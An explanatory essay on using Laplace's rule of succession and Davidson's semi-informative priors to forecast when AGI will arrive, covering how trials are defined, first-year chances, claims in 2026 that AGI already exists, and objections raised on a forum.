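Seventy years without AGI count as seventy failed trials only if AGI could have arrived in each of those years, each year was an equal attempt, and AGI hasn't arrived yet. People can reasonably doubt each of these conditions. Dropping the years in which nobody could have succeeded might raise the chance for 2027 from 1 in 72 to 1 in 47. Counting researchers' work instead of years can raise it to 1 in 10. Some people argued in 2026 that AGI already exists, in which case there is no future arrival to forecast.

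### Years with no chance of success

If the computers of 1957 were far too weak to run any AGI program, the failure to build AGI that year is no more evidence about 2027 than the failures of the eighteenth century are. In that case, 1957 should not be counted as a failed trial.

Leaving out the hopeless years is the same as choosing a later start date if they all came at the beginning, but some may have come in the middle. AI research has gone through several "winters", periods when interest and money dried up after earlier hopes failed. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that during the winter of the 1990s, people thought anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was "a nutcase".

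Even researchers with funding were mostly working on something other than AGI. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, people were using "artificial intelligence" for everything from chess programs to spam filters by about 2000. In 2001 a group of researchers who wanted to return to the field's 1956 ambition needed a new name for it, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence".

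A forecaster might exclude 25 of the seventy years because computers were too weak or hardly anyone was trying. The number 25 is only an example, since there is no agreed list of such years. She would have 45 failures left, so Laplace's rule would give a 1 in 47 chance of AGI arriving in 2027. The chance by the end of 2036 would rise from 12.3 to 17.9 percent, and the median would move from 2097 to 2072. It makes no difference which 25 years she excludes, because the rule uses only the number of failures.

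She might be unsure whether those years were hopeless. If she starts with equal weight on counting all seventy years and counting only 45, updating on the failures raises the weight on the shorter count to 61 percent, and her probability of AGI in 2027 is about 1 in 54. Or she might count each winter year as half a trial, so that the 25 years add 12.5 failures and the probability is about 1 in 60.

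One reason to be careful about leaving out AI winters is that people call a period a winter partly because its research disappointed them. Leaving out those years therefore tends to remove failures, which makes the estimated chance of success too high. A forecaster should instead choose which years to count by something she could have measured without knowing the results, such as how many people were working on the problem or how fast their computers were.

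AGI might also come from work that wasn't aimed at it. Training language models on the narrow-sounding task of predicting the next word of a text gave them abilities that nobody had trained them for directly. So a year in which few people were seeking general intelligence could still have had some chance of producing it.

The forecaster also has to decide whether there will be more winters. If 25 of every 70 future years are hopeless too, the next ten years contain only about 6.4 real trials, and the chance of AGI in them is 6.4/52.4, or 12.3 percent, the same figure she started with. Leaving out past winters raises the forecast only if she expects fewer of them in the future. She may well be right to expect that, but it is a prediction about AI research that the record of failures can't support.

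### When effort grows

The number of people working on AI has grown enormously since 1956, so it seems odd to count 1957 and 2026 as equal attempts. One alternative is to count each researcher-year (one person working for one year) as a trial. A year with more researchers then contains more trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

Let N be the total number of researcher-years so far, all of them failures. Laplace's rule gives a chance of M/(N + 1 + M) that one of the next M trials succeeds. If total effort grows at a steady rate g, it will be e^g times as large a year from now, so the coming year contains N(e^g − 1) trials. N is large enough that we can ignore the 1 in the denominator. The chance of success in the coming year is then

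N(e^g − 1) / (N × e^g) = 1 − e^(−g)

If effort grows by 11 percent a year, the rate Davidson uses for AI researchers in his central estimate, e^g is 1.11 and the yearly chance is 9.9 percent. The chance within ten years is 65 percent.

N has cancelled out, so the amount of effort that has already failed no longer matters. The start date hardly matters either, because most of the effort is recent. With 11 percent annual growth, more than half of all work on AI took place in the last seven years, and only about 2 percent before 1991. Ignoring everything before 1991 raises the probability for 2027 from 9.9 to 10.1 percent.

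We can also keep the idea that effort matters but define a trial as a 1 percent increase in total effort. A growth rate of 11 percent a year amounts to about 10.5 such increases, and this number is the same every year. If each year contains k trials and T years have failed, the chance for the next year is

k / (kT + 1 + k) = 1 / (T + 1 + 1/k)

With T at 70 and k at 10.5, this is 1 in 71, almost exactly the figure from counting years. This time the growth rate nearly cancels out, so the result depends mainly on the length of the record. Growth affects the forecast only if its rate changes. If effort grew twice as fast from now on as it has on average since 1956, each future year would contain as many trials as two ordinary years, and the chance by the end of 2036 would be 22 percent.

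Davidson also considers a definition between these two. For each year, it counts the 1 percent increases needed to go from one researcher to the number working that year. The number of trials per year then rises by a constant amount.

The table applies Laplace's rule to all four definitions. It assumes that the number of researchers and their total effort have both grown by 11 percent a year since 1956, and that the number of researchers started at one.

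| One trial is | Trials per year | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | Constant | 1 in 72 | 12.3% |
| A 1 percent increase in total effort | Constant | 1 in 71 | 12.5% |
| A 1 percent step in the size of the field, counted afresh each year | Rises steadily | 1 in 36 | 23% |
| A researcher-year | Grows by 11 percent a year | 1 in 10 | 65% |

Davidson found a similar spread in 2021. Under Laplace's rule, his estimated probability of AGI by the end of 2036 ranged from 14 to 71 percent depending on the definition of a trial, and was highest when each researcher-year counted as one. Over sixteen years, the formula above gives 71 percent if effort grows by about 8 percent a year. Davidson adds that the range is much narrower if the chance of success on the first trial is lower than Laplace's one half.

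### Why a percentage increase is the better trial

Davidson prefers to count percentage increases. He starts from an economic model in which A is the level of AI technology and progress depends on the number of researchers and on what they already know:

rate of progress = constant × number of researchers × A^φ

Past discoveries make new ones easier if φ is positive and harder if it is negative. As long as φ is below 1, adding up the progress over time makes A proportional to total effort raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). For example, if φ is one half, A is proportional to the square of total effort, so a 1 percent increase in total effort always raises A by 2.01 percent. Davidson then assumes that every 1 percent improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Every 1 percent increase in total effort therefore also has a constant, unknown chance of producing it.

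Counting researcher-years in the same way would be justified only if φ were exactly 1. In that case, the percentage rate at which technology improves would rise as the number of researchers grew. Studies of twentieth-century research instead find that technology improved at a roughly constant rate while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

Under the researcher-year definition, the chance of AGI in the next year stays at 9.9 percent however many years pass without it, as long as effort keeps growing by 11 percent a year. Davidson points out that a forecaster using this definition would give the same chance even after a million years of failure, which he considers unreasonable.

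We can also use part of the record to compare the two definitions. Suppose a forecaster gave them equal weight at the end of 1990, and effort has grown by 11 percent a year throughout. The chance of reaching the end of 2026 without AGI was about 1 in 43 if she counts researcher-years, and about 1 in 2 if she counts percentage increases in effort. After those 36 years without AGI, she puts 95 percent of her weight on percentage increases and gives AGI a 1.8 percent chance of arriving in 2027. Growing effort is therefore a good reason to raise the estimate somewhat above 1 in 72, but not much of a reason to raise it to 1 in 10.

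As Davidson admits, both definitions leave out the possibility that a field attracts more researchers because it is making progress. Its growth would then be evidence that AGI is closer, even without counting the extra attempts.

### Has AGI already arrived?

Laplace's rule needs a record in which every year is clearly a success or a failure. Microsoft and OpenAI needed similar clarity when they made part of their contract depend on AGI. According to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), they agreed in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they replaced the AGI condition with fixed dates in 2030 and 2032.

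A forecaster has to choose a definition of AGI. She can't use a date in its place, because the date is what she wants to predict. By some definitions, AGI has already arrived.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, uses one of the weakest definitions of AGI. He told Musser that generality is separate from level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely put a sentence together. He argues that once a system has mastered language, there is no fixed limit to what people can ask it to do. On these grounds, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived.

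In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that "by reasonable standards" we have generally intelligent machines, a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they judge machines as we judge people, by increasingly demanding evidence instead of a single test. The lowest level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. Only the highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They think the best language models have reached the first two levels and that this is enough to count as general intelligence.

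A blog reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that the argument shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI". An ordinary adult has general intelligence but can't do the work of the best mathematicians, lawyers and engineers. Davidson's AGI has to match any human at virtually every cognitive task, at no greater cost. Chen and his colleagues could therefore be right about general intelligence even if 2026 was a failed trial by Davidson's definition.

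The best-known claims in 2026 that AGI had arrived came from industry. On September 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" as the company released its model GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A few days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

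AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. We therefore can't use their statements to end the count, but we can compare Astra with published definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

Astra's results were uneven. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in an unfamiliar environment and makes it work out the rules and the goal, it scored 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between steps and 62.7 percent with the standard setup. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautioned that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) notes that Astra did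 worse on tasks closer to office work, scoring 41.4 percent on AutomationBench and 59.3 percent on a test of complex professional tasks.

People wouldn't score 100 percent either, so these percentages don't show whether Astra outperforms them. Huxiu offers more practical evidence from a San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, partly because the AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without thinking about it. Huxiu also reports that Astra could work alone for about 12 hours on tasks it completed half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it had to succeed 80 percent of the time. In 2021 Davidson listed running a company among the tasks where AI was nowhere near human performance. The gap has clearly narrowed, but an AI that runs a shop this badly doesn't match any human at virtually every task.

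Other replies rely on different ideas of what AGI should be. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than a person reads, whereas current models need most of the Internet. Goertzel said that Astra did only what he could have done himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Davidson's definition concerns what the software can do and what it costs, so it doesn't include Bach's requirement. Goertzel's complaint is more relevant to it if people can do creative work that the software can't.

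Economists have suggested looking at real interest rates, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). If AI were about to cause explosive growth, people would expect to be much richer soon and would have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. But interest rates reflect what investors expect to happen to the economy, and software could meet Davidson's definition before investors noticed, or without causing explosive growth.

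Huxiu's essay also argues that the disagreement itself proves AGI hasn't arrived, because nobody would dispute the arrival of real AGI. I don't think this follows from the evidence.

 People who use different definitions could go on disagreeing about a machine that did every job in the world.

### What the definition does to the count

By Agüera y Arcas's definition, AGI arrived with the first large language models. If we date their arrival to GPT-3 in 2020, the record is 63 failures followed by a success. At the end of 2019, Laplace's rule would have given that success a chance of 1 in 65. The rule now has no first arrival left to forecast. By Davidson's definition, 2026 was another failure, and the chance of success falls from 1 in 71 for 2026 to 1 in 72 for 2027.

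Even a small doubt about whether the latest trial failed therefore changes the forecast a lot, although counting one more failure barely changes it. Suppose a forecaster uses Davidson's definition and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that some existing system already meets it, perhaps one that its developer hasn't released. Her probability that AGI will exist by the end of 2027 is then 5 percent plus 1/72 of the remaining 95 percent, or 6.3 percent. Her doubt about the present contributes 5 of those 6.3 percentage points, and Laplace's rule contributes the other 1.3.

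She also has to keep the definition fixed. Musser writes that people in the field used to redraw the boundary between human and machine after every advance, such as the programs that won at chess and Go. If they always redraw it in time, no year can count as a success. Each failure is then certain in advance, so it is no better as evidence than a failure in a year when computers were too slow to succeed.

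### The same number for every unmet goal

Laplace's rule gives any goal that people have pursued since 1956 without success the same 1 in 72 chance of being achieved next year, however hard it is. The definition of AGI affects this probability only by changing the number of failures, even though a stricter definition ought to make AGI less likely to arrive next year.

At the end of 1996, Laplace's rule gave a 1 in 42 chance that a computer would beat the world chess champion in a match the following year, and the same chance that AGI would arrive. The two forecasts diverged only after IBM's Deep Blue won its match in 1997, because the rule can't be used to distinguish an easy goal from a hard one until someone has achieved the easy one.

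The equal figures are also hard to believe together. Suppose superintelligence means software that far exceeds every human at every cognitive task, so it can't arrive before AGI. Nobody has built it since 1956 either, so Laplace's rule also gives it a 1 in 72 chance of arriving in 2027, and the same chance as AGI by every later date. Both forecasts can be right only if the two are certain to arrive together. Anyone who thinks AGI might come even a few years before superintelligence therefore can't use Laplace's rule with the same start date for both.

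Davidson discusses a similar worry about much stranger events, such as the coming of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone, which alchemists believed would turn lead into gold. He replies that a forecaster should use different inputs for these events. Alchemists began work long before 1956, hardly anyone is still trying, and their goal is much more likely to be impossible than AGI is. He adds that the forecaster should start with a lower chance of success on the first trial, because no serious scientific field is working towards the philosopher's stone.

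This is a reasonable defence of Davidson's method but not of Laplace's rule, which fixes the chance of success on the first trial at one half and gives no weight to the possibility that the goal is impossible. Even with Davidson's method, the forecaster has to judge how much harder one goal is than another. Davidson admits that his own judgements might not change if the definition of AGI were slightly easier or harder to meet, and Epoch AI lists this among the weaknesses of his framework.

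## The even chance of success in the first year

At the end of 1956, Laplace's rule gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in 1957 and a 91 percent chance of arriving within ten years. Jeffreys' prior gave 50 percent and 82 percent. Davidson's main objection to using either prior for AGI is that these early forecasts are too high, and he thinks the priors still make the chance too high today.

The rule gives the same chances to any project that hasn't started yet, however ambitious. If ten research fields set out today to build something like AGI, then by this rule we should expect five of them to succeed within a year and nine within ten years, which is far too many.

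### Why seventy failures don't correct the mistake

A bad forecast for 1957 still matters, even though the forecaster has had seventy years to correct it. Seventy failures have lowered her estimate of AGI's yearly chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72. But suppose a more sceptical colleague gave AGI a 1 in 300 chance of arriving in 1957. The Laplace forecaster won't reach that estimate until the end of 2254, after 298 failures.

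The Laplace forecaster doubts that AGI will arrive soon only because past attempts have failed, while her colleague also expected a long wait from the start. If the Laplace forecaster corrected the even chance she gave 1957 to a lower one, her forecast for 2027 would fall too.

### Choosing the first-year chance separately

Davidson's repair is to choose the chance of success on the first trial, which he calls the first-trial probability, instead of letting the prior fix it at one half. Call it 1/N. If the prior has *a* virtual successes, they must make up 1/N of all the virtual trials, so there are *a*N virtual trials in total. After n real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

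*a*/(*a*N + n) = 1/(N + n/*a*)

With one virtual success in N virtual trials, the chance of success in the next year after n years of failure is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success within the next t years is t/(N − 1 + n + t). Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. The table uses one virtual success and the seventy failures up to the end of 2026.

| Chance in 1957 | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 | Even chance by the end of |
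|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 1 in 72 | 12.3% | 2097 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 1 in 170 | 5.6% | 2195 |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 1 in 370 | 2.6% | 2395 |

The failures lower the yearly chance much less when N is large. They divide Laplace's starting chance of 1 in 2 by 36, but reduce a starting chance of 1 in 300 by only about a fifth.

Davidson's central choice for the first-year chance is 1 in 300. He reached it by comparing AGI with ambitious technologies that scientific fields have tried to build, technologies they are trying to build now, inventions that transformed work and society, and notable mathematical conjectures. He considers all four comparisons weak and combined them by judgment instead of a formula. He thinks others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

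With one virtual success, a first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving within a century of the Dartmouth workshop and an even chance of arriving by 2255. Someone who finds that too pessimistic for 1956 should choose a smaller N, and the table shows how much difference this makes.

A forecaster can also get close to Laplace's figure without giving AGI an even chance in the first year. An even chance within ten years of 1956 means an N of 11. The chance for 2027 is then 1 in 81, the same as Moss's method gives with a natural unit of a decade.

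Under the formula, the long record of failure doesn't by itself make AGI very unlikely soon, though many people think it does. With one virtual success and a count of years from 1956, the failures alone can't bring the chance for the next ten years below 12.3 percent. It falls below 5 percent only if N is more than 121. Davidson also concludes from his own figures that very low forecasts come mainly from an expectation, formed before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

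### The start date matters less

A lower first-year chance also makes the choice of start date less important. Davidson calculated the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 for several start dates, counting failures up to the end of 2020. The last column gives his figures for a first-year chance of 1 in 300, and the middle column gives the chances under Laplace's rule for the same counts.

| Start date | Laplace's rule | First-year chance of 1 in 300 |
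|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43% | 4.8% |
| 1956 | 20% | 4.2% |
| 1945 | 17% | 4.1% |
| 1650 | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% |

Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 removes 44 failures. This more than doubles Laplace's figure but adds only 0.6 percentage points to the other figure, because 44 failures are few compared with the 299 virtual ones. Only the start in 5000 BC adds enough failures, about 7,000, to outweigh both priors.

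The last column keeps N at 300 for every start date, but a forecaster might want to change N with the start date. The best reason for starting in 2000 is that computers had become powerful enough for AGI to be possible. A forecaster who believes this might well give the first year of that period a better chance than she would have given 1957. In Davidson's calculations, a start in 2000 with a first-year chance of 1 in 50 gives 19 percent by 2036. So the start date can still matter a lot if the reason for moving it also justifies a higher first-year chance.

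### Testing the forecasts against the record

Under Laplace's rule, the seventy failures had a probability of 1 in 71, or 1.4 percent. Under a prior with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, they had a probability of 299/369, or 81 percent. The record is therefore about 57 times as probable under the second prior.

If a forecaster had given the two priors equal weight in 1956, updating on the failures since then would have reduced the weight on Laplace's to 1.7 percent. Her chance of AGI in 2027 would be about 1 in 346, close to what the sceptical prior gives alone. To weight them equally now, she would have had to start with 98 percent on Laplace's. Davidson used this argument in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum post that announced his work, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). He added that he wouldn't have given Laplace's rule much weight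 even at the start.

Even if AGI arrived in 2027, the result wouldn't be reversed. Laplace's rule gives seventy failures followed by a success a chance of about 1 in 5,100, while the sceptical prior gives it about 1 in 460. The sceptical prior would still be ahead by 11 to 1, because its low forecast for 2027 would be a smaller disadvantage than the early forecasts are for Laplace's rule.

But a factor of about eleven in the 57 to 1 ratio comes from the first ten years, when Laplace's rule made success nearly certain. The sixty years since then favour the sceptical prior by only about 5 to 1. The evidence is therefore weaker against someone who admits that the rule was useless in the 1950s and trusts it only after a few failures.

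The more pessimistic prior also always does better on this test as long as AGI hasn't arrived. The record had a 93 percent chance under a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000, which is higher than under 1 in 300, and a 100 percent chance under a prior on which AGI is impossible. So the test is good for identifying forecasts that were much too high, but it can't rule out that 1 in 300 is too high or too low. The record is only 1.4 times as likely under a first-year chance of 1 in 300 as under 1 in 100.

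Davidson also chose 1 in 300 in 2021, when he already knew about the first 64 failures. Only the six failures from 2021 to 2026 came later. Those six had a 91.5 percent chance under Laplace's rule and a 98.4 percent chance under the sceptical prior, a ratio of 1.07 to 1. So Davidson had almost all the evidence against Laplace's rule before he proposed the alternative. I think Laplace's rule is still the worse prior, because we can reject an even chance of AGI in 1957 without hindsight. But the margin of 57 to 1 shouldn't give anyone much confidence in the number 300.

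### If AGI never arrives

Both priors put no weight on p being exactly zero, so they imply that AGI is certain to arrive eventually if people keep trying. Even a million years of failure wouldn't change this, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior weight, and a weight of zero stays zero.

Philosophers noticed this problem when thinking about laws of nature, long before anyone applied the rule to AGI. In *On the Relation between Induction and Probability*, Broad (1918) imagined drawing m counters, all of them white, from a bag of n. If every possible number of white counters was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next one is white is (m + 1)/(m + 2), which is Laplace's rule. The chance that all the counters in the bag are white is only (m + 1)/(n + 1).

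Broad then replaced the counters with crows. Suppose we have seen a thousand of the billion crows that will ever live, and all were black. Under the rule, the next crow has a 99.9 percent chance of being black, but the chance that all crows are black is only about one in a million. Broad concluded that, on these assumptions, we could not realistically make enough observations to give a law of nature a noteworthy probability.

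"AGI fails to arrive in every year" has the same form as "all crows are black". After seventy years without AGI, Laplace's rule gives a 6.6 percent chance that it won't arrive in the next thousand years either, and this chance falls towards zero as we look further ahead.

The following year, the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, whose prior gives half a virtual success, published *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability*. They doubted that every composition of the bag should start with equal weight. Similar things tend to be found together, so a bag with only white balls, or no white balls, deserves more weight than one with a particular mixture. But they agreed with Broad that a law that is supposed to hold in every case can't become reasonably probable from experience alone, and wrote that "some further datum is required".

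Jeffreys later called it "preposterous" that, on Broad's calculation, we could never be reasonably sure that apple trees would always bear apples. In 1921, he and Wrinch proposed a remedy, which *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) describes. They gave the law itself some prior probability, however many cases it covers.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane published a formula for this in 1932. Suppose a forecaster starts with a weight of k on p being exactly zero and spreads the rest uniformly. After n failures, her weight on zero is

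(n + 1)k/(nk + 1)

Suppose she started with 10 percent on "never", the weight in Davidson's central estimate. With k = 0.1 and n = 70, the formula now gives "never" a probability of 7.1/8, or 89 percent. Odds give the same result. They began at 1 to 9 for "never", and seventy failures were 71 times as probable if AGI is impossible as they were under Laplace's rule, so the odds are now 71 to 9.

*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* gives a general formula for other first-year chances. With one virtual success and a first-year chance of 1 in N, n failures multiply the odds on "never" by 1 + n/(N − 1). For a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the factor is only 1.23, which raises the probability of "never" from 10 to 12 percent.

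| Chance in 1957 if AGI is possible | Weight on "never" in 1956 | Weight on "never" now | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 10% | 89% | 1 in 640 | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 16% | 1 in 202 | 4.7% |
| 1 in 300 | 10% | 12% | 1 in 421 | 2.3% |

When "never" starts with 10 percent, Laplace's rule gives the lowest chance of AGI in the next ten years, although it gave the highest when "never" had no weight. The more likely a forecaster thought first-year success was if AGI is achievable, the more strongly the failures since then count as evidence that it isn't. With "never" at 10 percent, the chance for the next ten years reaches its maximum of about 6.7 percent when the first-year chance is about 1 in 25.

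Davidson gave a similar example on the forum, starting with a 20 percent probability of "never" and counting the years without AGI through the end of 2020. He said Laplace's rule would raise the probability of "never" to 92 percent and give AGI a 1.6 percent chance of arriving by 2036. The formula gives 94 and 1.1 percent, which slightly strengthens his point. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the probability of "never" rises only to 29 percent, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3 percent.

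The 89 percent is hard to defend as a reasonable belief. Someone who was 90 percent sure in 1956 that AGI was achievable would have to become almost as sure that it isn't, merely because seventy years passed without it. Davidson treats swings of this size as a strong reason to keep the first-year chance below 1 in 20, and a weak reason to keep it below 1 in 100.

A defender of Laplace's rule could avoid the swing by giving "never" almost no weight. But for her probability of "never" to be below 10 percent today, she must have started with one below 1 in 640, which is a lot of confidence for someone whose prior is supposed to express ignorance. Even if human brains show that AGI is possible, people might never manage to build it. Davidson's own weight on "impossible" partly covers this, since he raised it in case AGI requires so many separate breakthroughs that a century of work would have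 a negligible chance of producing it.

Broad thought the rule could still play a "modest but useful" part in predicting the next few cases, even though it failed for laws. This offers limited reassurance for AGI forecasts, because how the rule treats the distant future also affects its forecast for the near future. Giving "never" a starting weight of 10 percent lowers the forecast for the next year from 1 in 72 to 1 in 640.

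### The defence of Laplace's rule

The best defence of the rule came from NunoSempere, a commenter on Davidson's forum post. He was still tempted to use Laplace's prior, though he said he hadn't fully digested the report. He first pointed out that the participants at Dartmouth were "gloriously optimistic". They proposed that ten people spend two months on the problem and thought this could produce a significant advance. If experts in 1956 had such high hopes, an even chance of success in the first year might not have been so unreasonable then.

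Davidson replied that he wasn't sure the participants would have put the chance as high as 50 percent for the first year or 90 percent for the first ten, and that they would have been wrong to do so. He listed some of the best examples of quick and dramatic technological progress, and the average time to reach a milestone was more than fifty years, even though the list left out the many projects that failed. But he agreed that the participants' optimism was some reason to choose a higher first-year chance.

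The proposal supports Davidson on the first year. It predicted a significant advance on one or more problems, such as getting machines to use language, which is a much smaller achievement than AGI. But NunoSempere's argument also works with a first-year chance below 50 percent. If the mood at Dartmouth justified an even chance within ten years, we get the 1 in 81 from earlier, and the record favors Davidson's forecast over that one by only about 6 to 1. The choice between them then depends on how much weight we give the hopes of a new field's founders. Founders know the subject better than anyone else, but they also tend to be optimistic about it, since people who expect a problem to take three centuries seldom start a field to solve it.

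NunoSempere also questioned whether Laplace's figure is too high. He calculated that if AGI doesn't arrive before 2028, the rule gives it about a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036. (He held the yearly chance fixed, which gives 10.4 percent. The exact rule gives 9.9 percent after 72 failures.) His 10 percent figure is well inside Davidson's range of 1 to 18 percent and close to Davidson's central estimate of 8 percent.

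Davidson answered that the two figures are based on different information. His 8 percent assumes only that AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2020. If he rules out AGI through 2028, as NunoSempere did for Laplace's rule, his estimate falls to about 4 percent. The top of his range falls to 9 percent, close to Laplace's figure, but he reaches 9 percent only by forecasting that the resources going into AI research will grow faster than in the past. Laplace's rule includes no such forecast, so the agreement is a coincidence.

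His report also considers a case that has since become relevant, in which AGI has not arrived by the end of 2025. His central estimate for 2036 then falls to 4.6 percent, while Laplace's rule gives 13.6 percent. The rule gives two and a half to three times Davidson's central figure whether the record stops in 2020, 2025 or 2028. The gap would be wider if he counted only calendar years as trials, because his central estimate also includes models in which trials depend on researchers' work and computing power, and those models raise it.

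### Counting the failures twice

NunoSempere's most serious objection was that Davidson might be counting the same evidence twice. Davidson lowers the first-year chance because AGI is a highly ambitious goal, and then lowers the estimate again for each year of failure. But perhaps we know that AGI is so ambitious only because researchers have failed to build it.

Davidson thought people could have called AGI highly ambitious in 1956, since it would automate nearly all labour. He also had trouble finding any comparison that supported a first-year chance above 1 in 50. But he conceded that knowing about the failures might have influenced his preferred range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which would make it too conservative.

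Double counting would matter most if Davidson's 1 in 300 already included all 64 failures up to 2020 and was really his estimate for 2021. The chance for 2027 should then reflect only the six failures since, which makes it 1 in 306 instead of 1 in 370. The error is larger with 1 in 100, where the chance for 2027 would be 1 in 106 instead of 1 in 170. Both corrected chances are still below Laplace's 1 in 72. Double counting would make Davidson's figures somewhat too low, but it can't explain most of the difference.

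NunoSempere later added what he called a random thought about anthropics, the study of how our own existence affects what we can learn from evidence. If AGI had arrived early and killed everyone, nobody would be here to notice, so survivors would see a record of failure whatever the true chance had been. Perhaps, then, they shouldn't update on it. At least for dangerous kinds of AGI, this would remove the 57 to 1 evidence against Laplace's rule, but also the seventy failures that the rule counts. The forecaster would then be back at an even chance for 2027, so the argument can't be used to defend 1 in 72.

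Another commenter, avturchin, suggested that the timing of our own interest is evidence that AGI is close. If the number of people interested in AI forecasting grows exponentially until AGI arrives, a typical one lives only about one doubling before it. If the number doubles every ten years, this gives AGI an even chance within ten years. This argument has the same problem as counting researcher-years, because the forecast never falls as long as interest keeps growing at the same rate.

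### Buildings and things nobody has seen before

Davidson uses the example of a new building to explain why he is suspicious of Laplace's rule. If someone sees that the building has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for about another month, they are ignoring the fact that most buildings last much longer. Using the rule leads to the same mistake whenever we have a reason, apart from the record so far, to expect a long wait.

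Issa Rice disagrees with this comparison in Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*. We know the guess about the building is bad because we have seen many other buildings. Someone who had never seen one and guessed a month would be incorrect, but the guess would still be reasonable, because any other method would also go wrong with so little data. Nobody has ever seen an AGI project succeed, so the forecaster may be in that person's position.

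Rice is right that the example is convincing because we know things about buildings that we don't know about AGI. But a person who had never seen a building would probably have seen trees, caves and tents, and could guess from these that large solid things don't usually fall down within a month or two. Likewise, people in 1956 had no earlier AGI projects to look at, but they could look at the histories of flight, medicine and chemistry. Those histories are too unlike AGI for us to choose between a first-year chance of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 1,000, but they are enough for us to conclude that the chance should have been much less than 1 in 2.

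## A constant chance and cumulative progress

Laplace's rule assumes that AI research has the same chance of producing AGI every year. Researchers in 2026 have faster computers, better methods and seventy years of earlier results, but under the rule their chance of success is the same as in 1957. Because the forecaster doesn't know that chance, she must lower her estimate of it after each year without AGI, however much researchers learned in that year.

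### Why the figure falls every year

*Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's shorter account of his framework, gives the rule's yearly chance of AGI as 1 in 66 for 2021, falling to 1 in 68 for 2023. By 2027 the chance is 1 in 72.

The fall doesn't depend on Laplace's particular prior. A failure multiplies the weight on each value of p by 1 − p, so high values lose more weight than low ones. Let m be the forecaster's average for p before the failure, and let v be the variance, a measure of how widely her weights are spread. Her average afterwards is

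m − v/(1 − m)

The variance is zero only if she is certain of p. A casino owner who knows the odds of her roulette wheel doesn't revise them after a losing spin, but anyone who is unsure of the value of a constant chance has to lower her estimate after each failure.

Between 2021 and 2027, the yearly chance of AGI under Laplace's rule fell by a twelfth, because the six years without AGI counted as six more failures. The calculation leaves out the progress made in those years, when the best language models went from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all the problems in the hardest level of FrontierMath.

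Fermat's last theorem is an older example. Pierre de Fermat wrote down the claim around 1637, and Andrew Wiles completed the proof in 1994. With yearly trials from 1637, Laplace's rule would have put the chance of a proof in 1994 at 1 in 358, lower than for any earlier year. But in 1986 Kenneth Ribet had shown that the theorem would follow from part of another conjecture, which gave Wiles a route to it. Mathematicians had good reason to be more hopeful after Ribet's result, yet under the rule the chance of a proof fell the next year because 1986 had passed without one.

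Laplace's rule gives a lower chance of success after each year of failure, so its estimate is at its lowest so far when a project succeeds. This alone doesn't make the estimate wrong. Someone who has waited a long time for a bus may be right to suspect that it isn't coming, even if it then comes. The estimate is misleading only when the years of failure also brought success closer.

### Research that builds on itself

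Suppose someone is looking for her keys, which are in one of ten drawers. The first drawer has a 1 in 10 chance of holding them. If they aren't there, the second has a 1 in 9 chance, and if they aren't in the first nine, the tenth must hold them. Each failure makes the next attempt more likely to succeed because it leaves fewer places where the keys could be.

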